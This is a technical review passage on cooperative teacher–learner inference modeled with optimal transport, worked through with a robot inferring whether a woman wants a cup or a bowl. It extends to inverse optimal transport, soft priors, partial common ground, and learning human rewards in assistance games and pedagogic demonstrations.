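1. Both agents scale M to row sums r and column sums c_{k−1}, which gives the joint plan P_k.
2. The teacher, who means h throughout, draws a datum d with probability P_k(d,h) / c_{k−1}(h).
3. The learner divides row d of P_k by r(d) and takes the result as its new belief c_k.
4. The teacher does the same division. She knows M, r, c₀ and every datum so far, so she can work out c_k without asking.

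The learner still updates by Bayes' rule, with c_{k−1} as the prior and this round's teaching plan as the likelihood. Unlike an ordinary likelihood, the teaching plan changes from round to round.

The theory assumes finitely many data and hypotheses, a shared starting belief that gives the true hypothesis some probability, and a table M with no zeros and no two proportional columns. Zeros can violate the condition for a joint plan to exist. If M has a zero for datum d and the true hypothesis h, all of d's probability r(d) has to come from the other hypotheses. Successful teaching would eventually raise the learner's belief in h above 1 − r(d), leaving the other hypotheses with less than r(d) in total, so the next round would have no joint plan.

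### Two rounds with the cup and the bowl

Take M = [0.8 0.4; 0.2 0.6] with a uniform r and a uniform start, and suppose the woman first makes the short reach. The robot's belief in the cup rises to 0.710, as in the single-round problem. The second round has column sums (0.710, 0.290), and scaling gives the joint plan

P₂ = [0.439 0.061; 0.272 0.228]

to three decimals. Its cross ratio is still 6. Dividing the rows by 1/2 gives a belief in the cup of 0.877 after another short reach and 0.543 after a long one. Scaling the rows to 1 and the columns to twice the belief would double every entry of P₂ and lead to the same beliefs.

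The table compares this robot with an ordinary Bayesian robot, which treats M as the likelihood in every round.

| Gestures so far | Cooperative belief in the cup | Ordinary belief in the cup |
|---|---|---|
| short | 0.710 | 0.667 |
| short, short | 0.877 | 0.800 |
| short, long | 0.543 | 0.400 |
| long, short | 0.457 | 0.400 |
| long, long | 0.123 | 0.100 |

The cooperative robot's conclusion depends on the order of the gestures. A short reach followed by a long one favours the cup, and the reverse order favours the bowl. After a short reach, the column sums give the bowl less probability, but the quota r still requires long reaches half the time. The woman therefore has to make the long reach for 38% of her cup requests, up from 29% in the first round. A long reach in the second round is weaker evidence against the cup than it would have been in the first.

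Replanning after the first gesture also works better than choosing both gestures in advance. To model choosing in advance, we can treat each of the four two-gesture sequences as a single datum, with a uniform prior over the sequences and matrix entries that are products of entries of M. At the fixed point, the robot's belief in the cup is 0.857, 0.5, 0.5 or 0.143, depending on the sequence, so the two mixed sequences carry no information. The robot's expected belief in the right object is 0.628, compared with 0.644 with replanning.

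But an ordinary Bayesian robot also reaches 0.644 after two gestures from a woman who just draws them from M. In this example, two rounds of full mutual reasoning have practically no advantage over two rounds without it.

### Why the learner finds the true hypothesis

The paper's consistency result is that, under the assumptions above, the learner's belief in the true hypothesis converges to 1 as the number of rounds grows. One can prove this by first considering how the learner would interpret data from a source that isn't teaching any hypothesis.

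Suppose a machine draws every datum from r, and the learner interprets these data with the sequential algorithm. Its average belief in h after the next datum is

Σ_d r(d) × P_k(d,h)/r(d) = Σ_d P_k(d,h) = c_{k−1}(h)

because column h of the plan sums to the current belief. So belief goes up or down with each datum but stays the same on average. A bounded quantity with this property, known as a martingale, must settle down. It can settle only at a belief that no datum changes. If such a belief gave two hypotheses positive probability, both of their columns in the plan would be proportional to r. Their cross ratios would equal 1, so the columns of M would be proportional too, which the assumptions exclude. The learner therefore ends up certain of a single hypothesis, even though the data are meaningless. Since the average never moves, it ends up certain of h with probability c₀(h). Wang and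 colleagues state this as a theorem in *Generalized Belief Transport*.

A real teacher sends datum d in round k with probability P_k(d,h)/c_{k−1}(h). By the learner's rule, P_k(d,h) is r(d) times the new belief, so this probability equals r(d) × c_k(h)/c_{k−1}(h). When we multiply over the rounds, the intermediate beliefs cancel, and the probability of a whole sequence is

r(d₁) × … × r(d_k) × c_k(h)/c₀(h)

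For example, the woman makes two short reaches for the cup with probability 1/4 × 0.877/0.5 ≈ 0.44.

The teacher produces the same sequences as the meaningless machine, but multiplies the probability of each by a weight proportional to the belief in h that it leads to. In the long run, sequences that convince the learner of something else get weight 0, and those that convince it of h get weight 1/c₀(h). The sequences that convince it of h have total probability c₀(h) under the machine, so they have probability 1 under the teacher, and the learner is certain to reach the truth.

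The formula also shows that once the teacher has succeeded and c_{k−1}(h) is close to 1, the new belief can hardly differ from the old one, so she sends data at nearly the rates in r, whichever hypothesis she is teaching.

### How fast the belief converges

To find the speed, look at the rounds in which the learner is already nearly certain of h. Column h of the plan is then close to r, so the scaling must have multiplied row d by about r(d)/M(d,h). The same factor applies to the column of a rival h′, which becomes proportional to r(d) w(d), where

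w(d) = M(d,h′)/M(d,h)

Each datum multiplies the odds of h against h′ by the ratio of the two normalized columns. Averaging the logarithm of that ratio over r gives the growth per round, and the rival with the slowest growth determines the overall rate:

R(h) = min over h′ ≠ h of [log Σ r(d) w(d) − Σ r(d) log w(d)]

The learner's remaining doubt, 1 − c_k(h), shrinks roughly like exp(−kR(h)). When r is uniform, the expression in brackets equals log(A/G), where A and G are the arithmetic and geometric means of the ratios w(d). It is zero if all the ratios are equal, which means the two columns are proportional, and positive otherwise.

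For an ordinary Bayesian learner whose data come from column h of M, the corresponding rate is

R₀(h) = min over h′ ≠ h of Σ M(d,h) log [M(d,h)/M(d,h′)]

with the columns of M normalized to 1. This is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two columns. Setting r equal to column h in the formula for R(h) makes the two rates identical. So the asymptotic difference between cooperative and ordinary learning comes entirely from the data prior.

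Two tables show how much the data prior can matter. In both, r is uniform.

| M | True object | Cooperative rate | Ordinary rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| [0.8 0.4; 0.2 0.6] | cup | 0.357 | 0.335 |
| [0.8 0.4; 0.2 0.6] | bowl | 0.357 | 0.382 |
| [0.99 0.90; 0.01 0.10] | cup | 0.593 | 0.071 |
| [0.99 0.90; 0.01 0.10] | bowl | 0.593 | 0.144 |

With the graded gestures, cooperation is slightly faster for the cup and slightly slower for the bowl, and less than 1% slower on average. In the second table, people nearly always make the short reach, which gives an ordinary robot very little information. The uniform quota forces the woman to make the rare long reach half the time. At these rates, getting to odds of 99 to 1 takes about 8 rounds with cooperation. Without cooperation, it takes about 64 rounds for the cup and 32 for the bowl.

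For any two-by-two table with a uniform r, the cooperative rate depends only on the cross ratio, whereas the ordinary rate also depends on how common each datum is. Averaged over the two hypotheses, cooperation is faster whenever the same datum is more common under both. It is slower for symmetric tables of the form [a 1−a; 1−a a], but by at most log 2, or about 0.69 per round. When the top entry of each column is drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, cooperation has the higher average rate in about 68% of tables, according to numerical integration.

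The share approaches 100% as the number of data grows. Suppose each column is drawn uniformly at random from the probability distributions over n data. For two hypotheses, the ordinary rate then averages exactly 1 − 1/n. The cooperative rate grows without bound, roughly as log log n, which is about 1.5 for n = 100. Large random tables nearly always contain a few data that are very unlikely under h but not under h′. After scaling, these data hold most of the probability in the column for h′, so all the other data become strong evidence for h.

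However, random tables of this kind suit a uniform quota particularly well. A modeller with a specific table should compute both formulas, which is quick, before assuming that mutual reasoning will save time. The gain also depends on the quota. For both versions of M above, the cooperative rate falls if the woman makes the long reach for only one request in twenty.

### One wrong initial belief

In step 4, the teacher works out the learner's belief instead of observing it. Let c_k now be the belief she attributes to the learner and b_k the learner's actual belief. Both agents update correctly after each datum, but from different starting points. The learner's expected belief in the true hypothesis h, written E[b_k(h)], is also the probability that it picks h if it draws a hypothesis from b_k.

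In the last section, the woman assumed the robot's belief was (0.5, 0.5), but it was actually (0.6, 0.4). The table shows the results for this woman and robot over more rounds of the graded gestures. The last column is for an ordinary Bayesian robot with the same biased prior and a woman who draws her gestures from M.

| Rounds | Both uniform | Mismatched, cup | Mismatched, bowl | Ordinary, bowl |
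|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.588 | 0.684 | 0.484 | 0.500 |
| 2 | 0.644 | 0.738 | 0.538 | 0.571 |
| Limit | 1 | 1 | 0.8 | 1 |

The ordinary robot's bias disappears as evidence accumulates, but the cooperative robot's never does. In one of every five cases where the woman wants the bowl, the cooperative robot becomes permanently certain that she wants the cup.

The formula for the probability of a sequence explains the 0.8. Under the meaningless machine, the woman's estimate c_k(h) and the robot's belief b_k(h) both keep their initial averages. The woman's teaching weights each sequence by c_k(h)/c₀(h), so the robot's expected belief is the machine's average of b_k(h) c_k(h), divided by c₀(h). That product is at most b_k(h), and because (1 − b_k(h))(1 − c_k(h)) can't be negative, it is at least b_k(h) + c_k(h) − 1. Taking averages gives, for any number of rounds,

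1 − [1 − b₀(h)]/c₀(h) ≤ E[b_k(h)] ≤ b₀(h)/c₀(h)

If the teacher overestimates the learner's initial belief in the truth by a factor of two, the learner has at most a 50% chance of success, however long the lesson lasts.

With two hypotheses and a shared M, the limit is exactly b₀(h)/c₀(h), or 1 if that ratio exceeds 1. If two robots see the same data, the one that starts with the higher belief in the bowl keeps the higher belief after every round, because a larger column sum raises every entry of that column. So whenever the lower belief goes to 1, the higher one does too. Under the machine, the probability that both robots become certain of the bowl is therefore min(b₀, c₀). Dividing by c₀ gives the limit, which here is 0.4/0.5 = 0.8. The limit doesn't depend on M or the greediness λ, so clearer gestures get the robot to its final belief sooner but don't make that belief more likely to be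 right.

The error persists because the woman makes each gesture about half the time once she believes the robot has understood. A robot that is certain of one object, whether the bowl or the cup, expects a teacher who has succeeded, and so expects half short reaches and half long ones. Her gestures therefore give a mistaken robot no evidence of its error. An ordinary robot, by contrast, expects 80% short reaches for the cup and 40% for the bowl, so the frequencies keep providing evidence.

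The robot could avoid the problem if it knew what the woman assumed. It would run the algorithm from her uniform prior to find c_k, then multiply the resulting odds by its own prior odds of 1.5 in favour of the cup. Her odds for the true object grow without limit, so a constant factor of 1.5 soon stops mattering. The problem therefore comes from each agent assuming that the other is tracking the same belief, and not from the difference in priors itself.

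### Different tables and different kinds of partner

The bounds on E[b_k(h)] still hold if the agents have different versions of M, as long as both use the same r, because the averages under the machine depend only on each plan's row and column sums. When both agents start with uniform beliefs, the lower bound is zero or negative, so it guarantees nothing. It can't guarantee more, because a robot with the two columns of M swapped will always end up certain of the wrong object.

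When the agents disagree only slightly, applying the bounds from a later round gives a useful guarantee. After enough rounds, two agents with identical common ground would almost certainly be close to the truth. Each belief up to that point is a continuous function of M and the starting belief, so if the agents' tables and priors are close enough, the learner will almost certainly be near the truth too. Applying the lower bound from that round then leaves only a small probability of failure. The long-run success rate is therefore as close to 1 as desired, provided the initial disagreement is small enough.

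The abstract of *Sequential Cooperative Bayesian Inference* gives robustness as one reason to consider cooperation theoretically well-founded. The theory supports this if robustness means continuity. But an ordinary Bayesian learner is more robust in the long run, because it recovers completely from any prior that doesn't exclude the truth and from modest errors in M.

A pair can also fail because only one of them reasons about the other. Suppose the woman teaches sequentially and the robot is an ordinary Bayesian that takes M literally. In the long run she makes each gesture half the time, and such a learner settles on the hypothesis whose column is closest to the frequencies it sees. The bowl's column (0.4, 0.6) is much closer to (0.5, 0.5) than the cup's column (0.8, 0.2), so the robot eventually becomes certain of the bowl even when the woman wants the cup. Her early gestures favour the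 cup, but she stops favouring it once she believes the lesson is over.

The opposite combination does better. A cooperative robot that watches a woman draw her gestures from M always ends up certain of the cup when she wants the cup. When she wants the bowl, it can end up certain of either object. In that case 40% of her reaches are short, which is close enough to half to strengthen the belief of a robot that is already nearly certain of the cup.

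### Later sequential models

In *Generalized Belief Transport*, Wang and colleagues also let the cooperative learner estimate the data frequencies r from what it has seen, instead of knowing them in advance. They prove that this learner still becomes nearly certain of some hypothesis, and that the column for that hypothesis comes to match the observed frequencies.

They present it as an advantage that a learner whose table doesn't contain the true pattern can still learn it, by reshaping one of its existing hypotheses to fit. This helps a learner that only needs to predict what it will see next, since the name of the hypothesis doesn't matter for prediction. But a robot that has to fetch something needs the right name. If it reshapes "cup" to fit the gestures of a woman who wants the bowl, it will predict her gestures perfectly but bring her the cup.

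In sequential machine teaching, the learner updates by a fixed optimization algorithm, and the teacher chooses data to make that algorithm converge quickly. *Iterative Teaching by Label Synthesis* (2021) takes this approach and notes many similarities with cooperative inference, where teaching is also iterative. The main difference is that a learner with a fixed algorithm doesn't have to guess what the teacher believes about it. The teacher may still misjudge the learner, but the learner can't compound the error by misjudging the teacher.

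Another approach is to make the learner's belief visible. *Foresight Optimization for Strategic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a game in which a speaker has a target object in mind and reveals one of its features per turn. After each feature, the listener answers with the set of objects it still considers possible. The pair win when only the target is left and lose if the listener ever excludes it. The speaker sees the remaining candidates before she chooses the next feature, so she doesn't have to work them out from a starting point that may be wrong. In the example with the cup and the bowl, the robot could similarly move its hand towards the object it currently favours. If the woman thought it had understood that she wanted the bowl, but it moved towards the cup, she would know to keep teaching.

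## Estimating what the partner believes when it is not shared

The fixed point depends on M, r and c, and real partners rarely know each other's. Wang and colleagues (2019) call it implausible, even impossible, for two agents to have exactly the same common ground. Their linear correction helps only an agent who already knows how its partner differs. Other agents must infer the difference from the partner's behaviour or plan in a way that depends less on knowing it.

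### Working backwards from a plan to its cost

Suppose the robot keeps a record of the woman's gestures and the object she took in the end. The share of each gesture-object pair in the record estimates her joint plan P. The row and column sums of P are r and c, so the robot can estimate both priors too. To find M, the robot has to work backwards from the plan to the cost that produced it, a problem called inverse optimal transport.

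Different cost tables can produce the same plan, because tables with the same cross ratios scale to the same plan. *Discrete Probabilistic Inverse Optimal Transport* (Chiu, Wang and Shafto, 2021) describes all the cost tables that produce a given plan P. If P has no zeros, a cost table C produces it if and only if exp(−λC) has the same cross ratios as P. A table with m data and n hypotheses has mn costs but only (m−1)(n−1) independent cross ratios, which leaves m + n − 1 numbers free. For example, if the plan is proportional to [1 2 3; 2 3 1], two cross ratios, 3/4 and 2/9, constrain six costs.

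With the graded gestures, the woman's plan is [0.355 0.145; 0.145 0.355]. At λ = 1 it gives the robot a single equation:

C(short, bowl) + C(long, cup) − C(short, cup) − C(long, bowl) = log 6

The true table M = [0.8 0.4; 0.2 0.6] satisfies it, but so does [0.4 0.1; 0.6 0.9], in which people who want the cup usually make the long reach. Both tables scale to the same plan, so the robot can't tell them apart however many observations it makes. The free numbers are amounts one can add to a whole row or column of C. A row amount is the effort a gesture takes. It cancels when the pair compute their plan, so the robot can't recover it from the plan.

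Watching the woman in another household, where she has different priors, doesn't help either, because her plan there has the same cross ratios. The greediness λ is also uncertain. If the robot assumes λ = 2, it will conclude that M has a cross ratio of √6 ≈ 2.45 instead of 6. Nor can the robot tell from the plan how deeply she reasons, because with r = (0.6, 0.4) she would gesture the same way whether she was literal or fully cooperative.

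This ambiguity doesn't matter if the robot only has to predict her gestures and her λ stays the same. The robot can treat P as M^λ and scale it to any new priors. If she starts wanting the cup more often, scaling P to the new sums gives the same plan as the true M would. The ambiguity does matter when the goal is to learn the cost itself, for example when a machine tries to learn what a person values.

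Sampling error adds to the ambiguity. After 100 recorded requests, the estimated cross ratio is typically off by a factor of about 1.6, so the robot might find anything from 3.9 to 9.3, which corresponds to a trust in each gesture of 0.66 to 0.75. *Learning Universal Costs via Multi-Observation Inverse Optimal Transport* (2026) combines several observed plans by choosing the cost that minimizes the total divergence between the observed and predicted plans, which it reformulates as a convex optimization problem. Combining plans reduces the noise, but row and column amounts still cancel in each one.

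### A Bayesian answer

Earlier methods picked one cost table by imposing a structure on it, such as symmetry. Chiu and colleagues instead put a prior on cost tables and compute the posterior. Without noise, the likelihood of a cost table is 1 if it produces the observed plan and 0 otherwise. The posterior is therefore the prior restricted to the cost tables that produce that plan, and the data don't change their relative probabilities.

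A little outside knowledge can be enough to determine M. Suppose each column of M sums to 1 and the robot knows from elsewhere that people who want the cup make the short reach 80% of the time, or odds of 4 to 1. The cross ratio of 6 then implies odds of 4 to 6 for people who want the bowl, so the second column must be (0.4, 0.6). Chiu and colleagues show that for tables of any size, one known column determines all the others.

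The algorithm samples from the posterior by starting with the plan and multiplying its rows and columns by random factors. These moves never change a cross ratio, so every resulting table fits the plan, and the algorithm accepts or rejects each move according to the prior. If one entry of the plan is missing, one independent cross ratio can take any positive value, and the set of possible costs gains a dimension. Normally distributed noise in an entry has the same effect, except that costs whose cross ratio is close to the observed one remain more probable.

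In a test with known 10-by-10 costs, inference with a prior that favoured symmetric costs recovered them with a relative error below 0.00001. An earlier algorithm that forces costs to be symmetric did equally well. The researchers then added small random amounts to the costs to break the symmetry, and used a uniform prior. The error from inference was between 0.0001 and 0.001, about a tenth of the earlier algorithm's.

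The estimate was accurate despite the ambiguity because the example was favourable. The true costs were close to zero on the diagonal, costs can't be negative, and the prior fixed their total. Together these constraints leave the costs little room to vary, except by raising the cost of pairing i with j and lowering the cost of pairing j with i by the same amount. When the true costs are nearly symmetric, changes in either direction are about equally possible, so the posterior median is near the truth. A uniform prior does not ensure this accuracy for costs in general.

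Chiu and colleagues also analysed migration between nine European countries from 2002 to 2007, with countries of origin and destination in place of data and hypotheses. Larger flows had lower inferred costs, and stronger priors gave narrower distributions. In each of three cases, they added 4% noise to one flow, and the model's prediction for that flow was within 1% of the true value. They then removed each of these flows in turn and predicted it from the rest.

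| True flow | Prediction when missing |
|---|---|
| 452 | 3,699 |
| 6,635 | 7,462 |
| 16,560 | 12,349 |

The reported errors are below 35%, but they are calculated by dividing by the prior's average of about 12,550, not by the true flow. The first prediction is eight times too high. With the entry missing, the model has to rely on the prior for the cross ratio that includes it.

Inverse transport removes the need to share M, r and c in advance, but the observer must know what the teacher meant each time. A robot that sees only the gestures, and never learns which object the teacher wanted, can estimate only r. The observer also needs a value for λ to recover the costs themselves. The plan must also be graded, because a zero in a deterministic plan doesn't show how high the corresponding cost is.

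### Softening the priors

In *Generalized Belief Transport*, Wang and colleagues keep the cost table but relax the requirement that the plan match both priors. The learner chooses the non-negative table P that minimizes

Σ C(d,h) P(d,h) − ε_P H(P) + ε_r KL(row sums of P ‖ r) + ε_c KL(column sums of P ‖ c)

In the paper, the last two weights are ε_η and ε_θ. P no longer has to sum to 1, so the divergence becomes KL(a‖b) = Σ [a log(a/b) − a + b], and the entropy gains a similar term.

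The weight ε_P is 1/λ, so a small ε_P makes the learner greedy. The weight ε_r determines how firmly the learner expects each datum to occur with its prior frequency, and ε_c determines how firmly it keeps its current belief about the hypotheses. If ε_c = 0, the learner forgets its belief after every round. Multiplying C and all three weights by the same positive number does not change the result.

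Sinkhorn scaling still solves the problem, but with gentler steps. If K = exp(−C/ε_P), the row factors become

u(d) = [r(d) / Σ_h K(d,h) v(h)]^(ε_r/(ε_r+ε_P))

and the column factors have the same form. An infinite ε_r makes the exponent 1, which is the ordinary row step. At ε_r = 0 the exponent is 0 and the row step disappears. (The paper's pseudocode has exp(−ε_P C), which is correct only if ε_P = 1.)

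This makes ordinary Bayesian learning and cooperative learning two ends of one family. Both use ε_P = 1, C = −log M and ε_c = ∞, and they differ only in ε_r. At ε_r = 0, only the column step remains. It multiplies each column of the likelihood by the prior, and dividing each row by its sum then gives Bayes' rule. At ε_r = ∞, both steps are exact and the result is the cooperative plan. For the graded gestures with uniform priors, the robot's beliefs change as follows.

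| ε_r | Belief in the cup after a short reach | Belief in the cup after a long reach | Expected share of long reaches |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (ordinary Bayesian) | 0.667 | 0.250 | 0.400 |
| 1 | 0.686 | 0.267 | 0.445 |
| 5 | 0.702 | 0.282 | 0.480 |
| ∞ (cooperative) | 0.710 | 0.290 | 0.500 |

Wang and colleagues simulated learners along this line over many rounds, using a random five-by-five problem and 400,000 data sequences for each of nine values of ε_r. As expected from the previous section, the Bayesian learner always settled on the same hypothesis, while the cooperative learner settled on each hypothesis with a probability equal to its prior. Across the learners in between, the behavior shifted gradually from one pattern to the other.

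A soft quota can eliminate the permanent errors that the robot with the biased prior made in that section. Suppose the woman and the robot both plan with ε_r = 0.5. Once she believes that the robot has understood, she makes the short reach 72% of the time for the cup and 43% of the time for the bowl, instead of 50% for both. A robot that is wrongly certain of the cup expects the short reach 72% of the time but sees it 43% of the time, so it gradually corrects its belief. In this example, the errors disappear for any ε_r up to about 1.

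However, the agents must soften their quotas together. If the robot uses ε_r = 0.5 while the woman keeps the strict quota, the robot eventually becomes certain that she wants the bowl even when she wants the cup, as the ordinary Bayesian robot did.

A finite ε_c helps a learner follow a partner whose intentions change. Wang and colleagues simulated a source that moved through a repeating cycle of 18 data distributions. The average beliefs of the Bayesian and cooperative learners settled, while those of a learner with finite weights kept following the cycle. In a related test with ε_r = ε_c = 10, the learner's average belief followed the source's changes with smaller movements, tracing a loop with about 16% of the area of the source's loop.

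Soft quotas also affect the inverse problem. If all three weights are finite and P has no zeros, setting the derivative of the objective to zero gives

C(d,h) = −ε_P log P(d,h) − ε_r log [row sum d / r(d)] − ε_c log [column sum h / c(h)]

An observer who knows the weights and the priors can therefore recover the cost exactly, including the cost of each gesture, but can no longer read r from the row sums of P. If the woman seldom makes the long reach, the robot can't tell whether the reach tires her or she has a low r for it, unless it knows one of the two from another source.

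This family of learners makes an agent less dependent on exact values of r and c, and the learner can also estimate r as data come in. It does not address disagreement over M, because every learner in the family takes the cost table as given.

### Partial common ground

Hao, Jhaveri and Shafto, in *Common Ground in Cooperative Communication* (2023), object that the earlier models assume away the main difficulty of communication. Both agents' costs lead to the same joint plan, as if one agent were talking to itself. They define common ground more loosely, as a pair of sets. One set contains the joint plans the teacher might use, which all have column sums c. The other contains the joint plans the learner might use, which all have row sums r. The agents know less about each other when the sets are larger.

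The agents look for a teacher's plan P_T and a learner's plan P_L, one from each set, that minimize

KL(P_T‖P_L) + (ε − 1) KL(P_T‖r×c) + δ KL(row sums of P_T‖r)

where r×c is the table with entries r(d) c(h). The first term measures how much the agents disagree, the second how strongly the teacher's data depend on the hypothesis, and the third how far she departs from the learner's expected data frequencies.

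Suppose the woman and the robot know only each other's priors, which are both uniform. If ε is above 1, the best plan makes the gestures useless. If ε = 1, every plan is optimal as long as both agents use it, which is the same indeterminacy that the two Bayesian equations had without M. If ε is below 1, the two perfect codes are equally good, including the one in which the short reach means the bowl, so the pair needs more common ground to choose between them. If the learner's set contains only the literal learner's plan, and δ grows without limit, the teacher's plan becomes the usual Sinkhorn limit with λ = 1/ε. With ε = 1 and a finite δ, the teacher again has a soft quota, with δ in the role of ε_r.

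In their simulations, Hao and colleagues represented the teacher's plan with one neural network and the learner's with another. They varied common ground through the networks' starting weights, which they drew at random from between −p and p. A small p makes the initial plans nearly uniform and therefore similar, and a large p makes them sparse and varied.

The first simulations used equal numbers of data and hypotheses, from 5 to 80, with ε = 1 and 50 random starts for each size. Different starts led to different plans, as the theory predicts, and sparse starts led to a higher Cooperative Index. The next simulations used 20 of each and raised ε from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1, with 100 starts per step. As ε increased, the teacher's and learner's plans moved closer together and the index tended to rise.

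In another test, the hypotheses were points in a continuous space, and the teacher had 100 data to describe them. As p rose from 0.01 to 0.8, the learner's reconstructions of the points got worse, varied more between starts, and relied on fewer of the data. Hao and colleagues attribute this to less common ground.

The simulations contain no human data, and the training procedure limits what we can learn from them about partners who don't know each other. Training adjusts both networks to minimize one loss that includes both plans, so each network adapts throughout to the other's actual plan, which a stranger couldn't access. Hao and colleagues also say that how agents determine their common ground is a separate problem that must be solved first. Their agents must share the priors, the two sets of candidate plans and the objective before they begin. The model therefore describes communication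 with incomplete common ground but doesn't infer that common ground during an exchange.

### Inferring what the speaker knows

Psychologists often study common ground with the Director task, in which a participant follows the instructions of someone who can't see all the objects. Many participants do badly, and researchers have taken this as evidence that people make limited use of what they know about other minds. *Joint inferences of speakers’ beliefs and referents based on how they speak* (Rubio-Fernández and Jara-Ettinger, 2018) proposes a probabilistic model in which the listener does infer common ground, using a single utterance to work out both what the speaker is referring to and what she knows about the scene.

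The same idea applies if the robot isn't sure that the woman has noticed the bowl. Suppose it assigns a probability of 0.50 that she has. If she sees only the cup, she wants the cup, and she makes the long reach 20% of the time, as in M. If she sees both objects, she is equally likely to want either and follows the cooperative plan, so she makes the long reach 50% of the time. After a long reach, the probability that she has noticed the bowl rises from 0.50 to 0.71, and the probability that she wants it rises from 0.25 to 0.51. A short reach lowers the probability that she has noticed the bowl to 0.38.

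The robot no longer needs to know what the woman knows, but it needs a list of what she might believe, a prior over those possibilities, and a model of how she would gesture in each case. If she has a misunderstanding that isn't on the list, the robot will attribute her gesture to whichever listed possibility fits best. She may also be wrong about which possibilities the robot is considering, and modeling that would require another list.

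Conversation offers more direct evidence. *Distributed Partial Information Puzzles* (2026) tests large language models and a rule-based system on inferring the shared beliefs of people who build a structure together, using their speech, gestures and actions. The rule-based system updates a person's beliefs directly from what they see. If a participant expresses doubt about a belief, the system temporarily removes them from the group that shares it, and if someone explicitly denies the belief, the system deletes it from the common ground. These rules need no matrix or priors, but they track only what participants have shown or said, whereas the woman's M and r consist of habits she may never put into words.

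## What the results guarantee for learning values from demonstrations

So far the woman has wanted the robot to fetch an object from a short list. She may also want it to learn what she values, so that it can act for her when she isn't there to ask. Inverse reinforcement learning is a way to infer a person's reward function from her actions. The reward function is a rule that scores outcomes by how much she wants them. Standard methods assume that she acts only to pursue her own goals. The teacher–learner theory applies if she also acts to inform the robot.

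### Demonstrations as data, rewards as hypotheses

Each datum is now a demonstration, either a single action or a trajectory (a sequence of actions), and each hypothesis is a reward function. M(d,h) is the probability that a person with reward h would produce demonstration d if she weren't teaching. *Literal or Pedagogic Human?* (Milli and Dragan, 2019) describes learning from demonstrations in these terms and solves it with the two Bayesian equations when the aim is accurate inference.

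Researchers often fill in M by assuming that people choose better actions more often:

M(d,h) ∝ exp[β V(d,h)]

Here V(d,h) is the total reward that d earns under h, and β measures how reliably the person picks rewarding actions. Her choices are random at β = 0 and approach optimal as β grows.

As with the long reach, the effort of a long route cancels in the scaling, and the data prior r alone determines how often people take one. If r is uniform over all routes of up to twenty steps, the woman in this model mostly takes long, wandering routes, because there are far more long routes than short ones. The greediness λ only rescales β, since M^λ is proportional to exp[λβV].

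Suppose the robot watches the woman take one of two blocks, red or blue. She either wants only red or accepts both colours. In the first case she always takes red, and in the second she takes each colour half the time, so M = [1 0.5; 0 0.5], with "takes red" as the first row and "wants only red" as the first column. With uniform priors, the fixed point is the identity matrix because M is triangular. A teacher who accepts both colours always takes blue, because the robot can learn that blue is acceptable only by seeing her take it.

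### Assistance games

*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) describes the wider problem as a game between a human and a robot, which many researchers now call an assistance game. It consists of a set of world states, a set of actions for each player, the probabilities of moving between states after both have acted, a set of possible reward parameters θ, a starting distribution, and a discount factor for later rewards. Only the human sees θ. Both players see each other's actions and receive the same reward, which depends on the state, the two actions and θ. The robot therefore works for the human's reward from the start, without knowing what it is. The game doesn't reward teaching or learning directly, but both players have a reason to do it.

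In an example from Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, a person makes two paperclips, two staples or one of each, and a robot then makes ninety of one kind or fifty of each. A paperclip is worth θ and a staple 1 − θ. When θ is 0.52, a person who ignores the robot makes two paperclips, worth 1.04. The robot concludes that she prefers paperclips and makes ninety of them, worth 46.8. If she makes one of each instead, her items are worth only 1.00, but a robot that understands her makes fifty of each, worth 50. The robot's output is then worth 3.2 more, which outweighs the 0.04 she gives up. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that expert behaviour is not, in general, part of the best pair of policies, even when the robot expects an expert.

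Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also showed that finding the best pair of policies reduces to a planning problem for a single agent with incomplete information. To act optimally, the robot needs to remember only the current state of the world and its belief about θ, much as the sequential teaching algorithm carries only the learner's latest belief from round to round. But the best pair of policies requires the human and robot to coordinate perfectly before the human learns θ, and they left how to choose between equally good pairs to future work.

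Fisac, Gates and colleagues (2017), in *Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment*, replaced the perfectly rational human with a noisy one. She chooses each action with probability proportional to exp(βQ), where Q is the total reward the team can expect after that action. Q depends on what the robot will infer from the action, and the robot's inference depends on how she chooses, so each turn requires a fixed point. Their test case is a simulated kitchen where the robot doesn't know which recipe the human has in mind. In one episode it wrongly believes that she wants salad. She waits instead of adding spinach, and because a teacher who wanted salad would have added it, the robot realizes that she wants soup. With four possible recipes, the pair cooked the right one at these rates:

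| Human's reliability | Literal human and robot | Human teaches, robot expects it |
|---|---|---|
| β = 1 | 24% | 29% |
| β = 2.5 | 38% | 70% |
| β = 5 | 46% | 97% |
| Perfectly rational | 71% | 100% |

The gains are large, but they were measured only with a simulated human that follows exactly the model the robot assumes. This is the most favourable case for mutual reasoning.

Fisac and colleagues warn that the fixed point may not be unique. A human could press a red button to ask for a red object and a blue button for a blue one, or do the reverse, and either convention works if both parties follow it. They expect people to settle on the more natural pairing. In the transport theory, that preference would have to come from M. If the buttons have no prior meaning, M = [1 1; 1 1], and with uniform priors Sinkhorn scaling returns the useless plan rather than either code. If matching colours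 are slightly associated, with a cross ratio of 1.1, each button succeeds with a probability of only 0.51 at λ = 1, but 0.99 at λ = 100.

Wang and colleagues call this model one-step and deterministic. That describes the robot's choice of action, but not the human's noisy choice or the fixed point at every turn. The model also has no data prior, and its human cares about the finished meal rather than the robot's belief. The theorems about Sinkhorn scaling therefore don't apply to it without further proof.

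### Showing and doing

In *Showing versus Doing*, Ho, Littman and colleagues (2026) tested whether people change their behaviour when they demonstrate a task. The work dates from 2016, when they presented it at NeurIPS. They model the demonstrator as a one-step teacher with exponent α, who picks trajectories for an observer who assumes the demonstrator is just doing the task. The model has no separate term for the effort of a trajectory, so it predicts that demonstrators will sometimes go in loops to signal something to the observer. To keep the list of trajectories finite, they set a maximum length and left out trajectories that someone doing the task would almost never take.

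The first experiment had usable data from 59 participants, who moved through a grid with three possible goals. Half earned a bonus for reaching the right goal. The others, the demonstrators, earned a bonus based on how well a partner did after seeing their moves. One goal was up and to the right of the start. Going right first could look like heading for another goal in the lower right corner, so the model predicts that demonstrators will go up first. Across the two goals where the model made such a prediction, demonstrators took the more informative approach in 1.82 of three trials on average, compared with 1.05 for the other participants. Demonstrators also swerved more on the way to the third goal, which the model did not predict.

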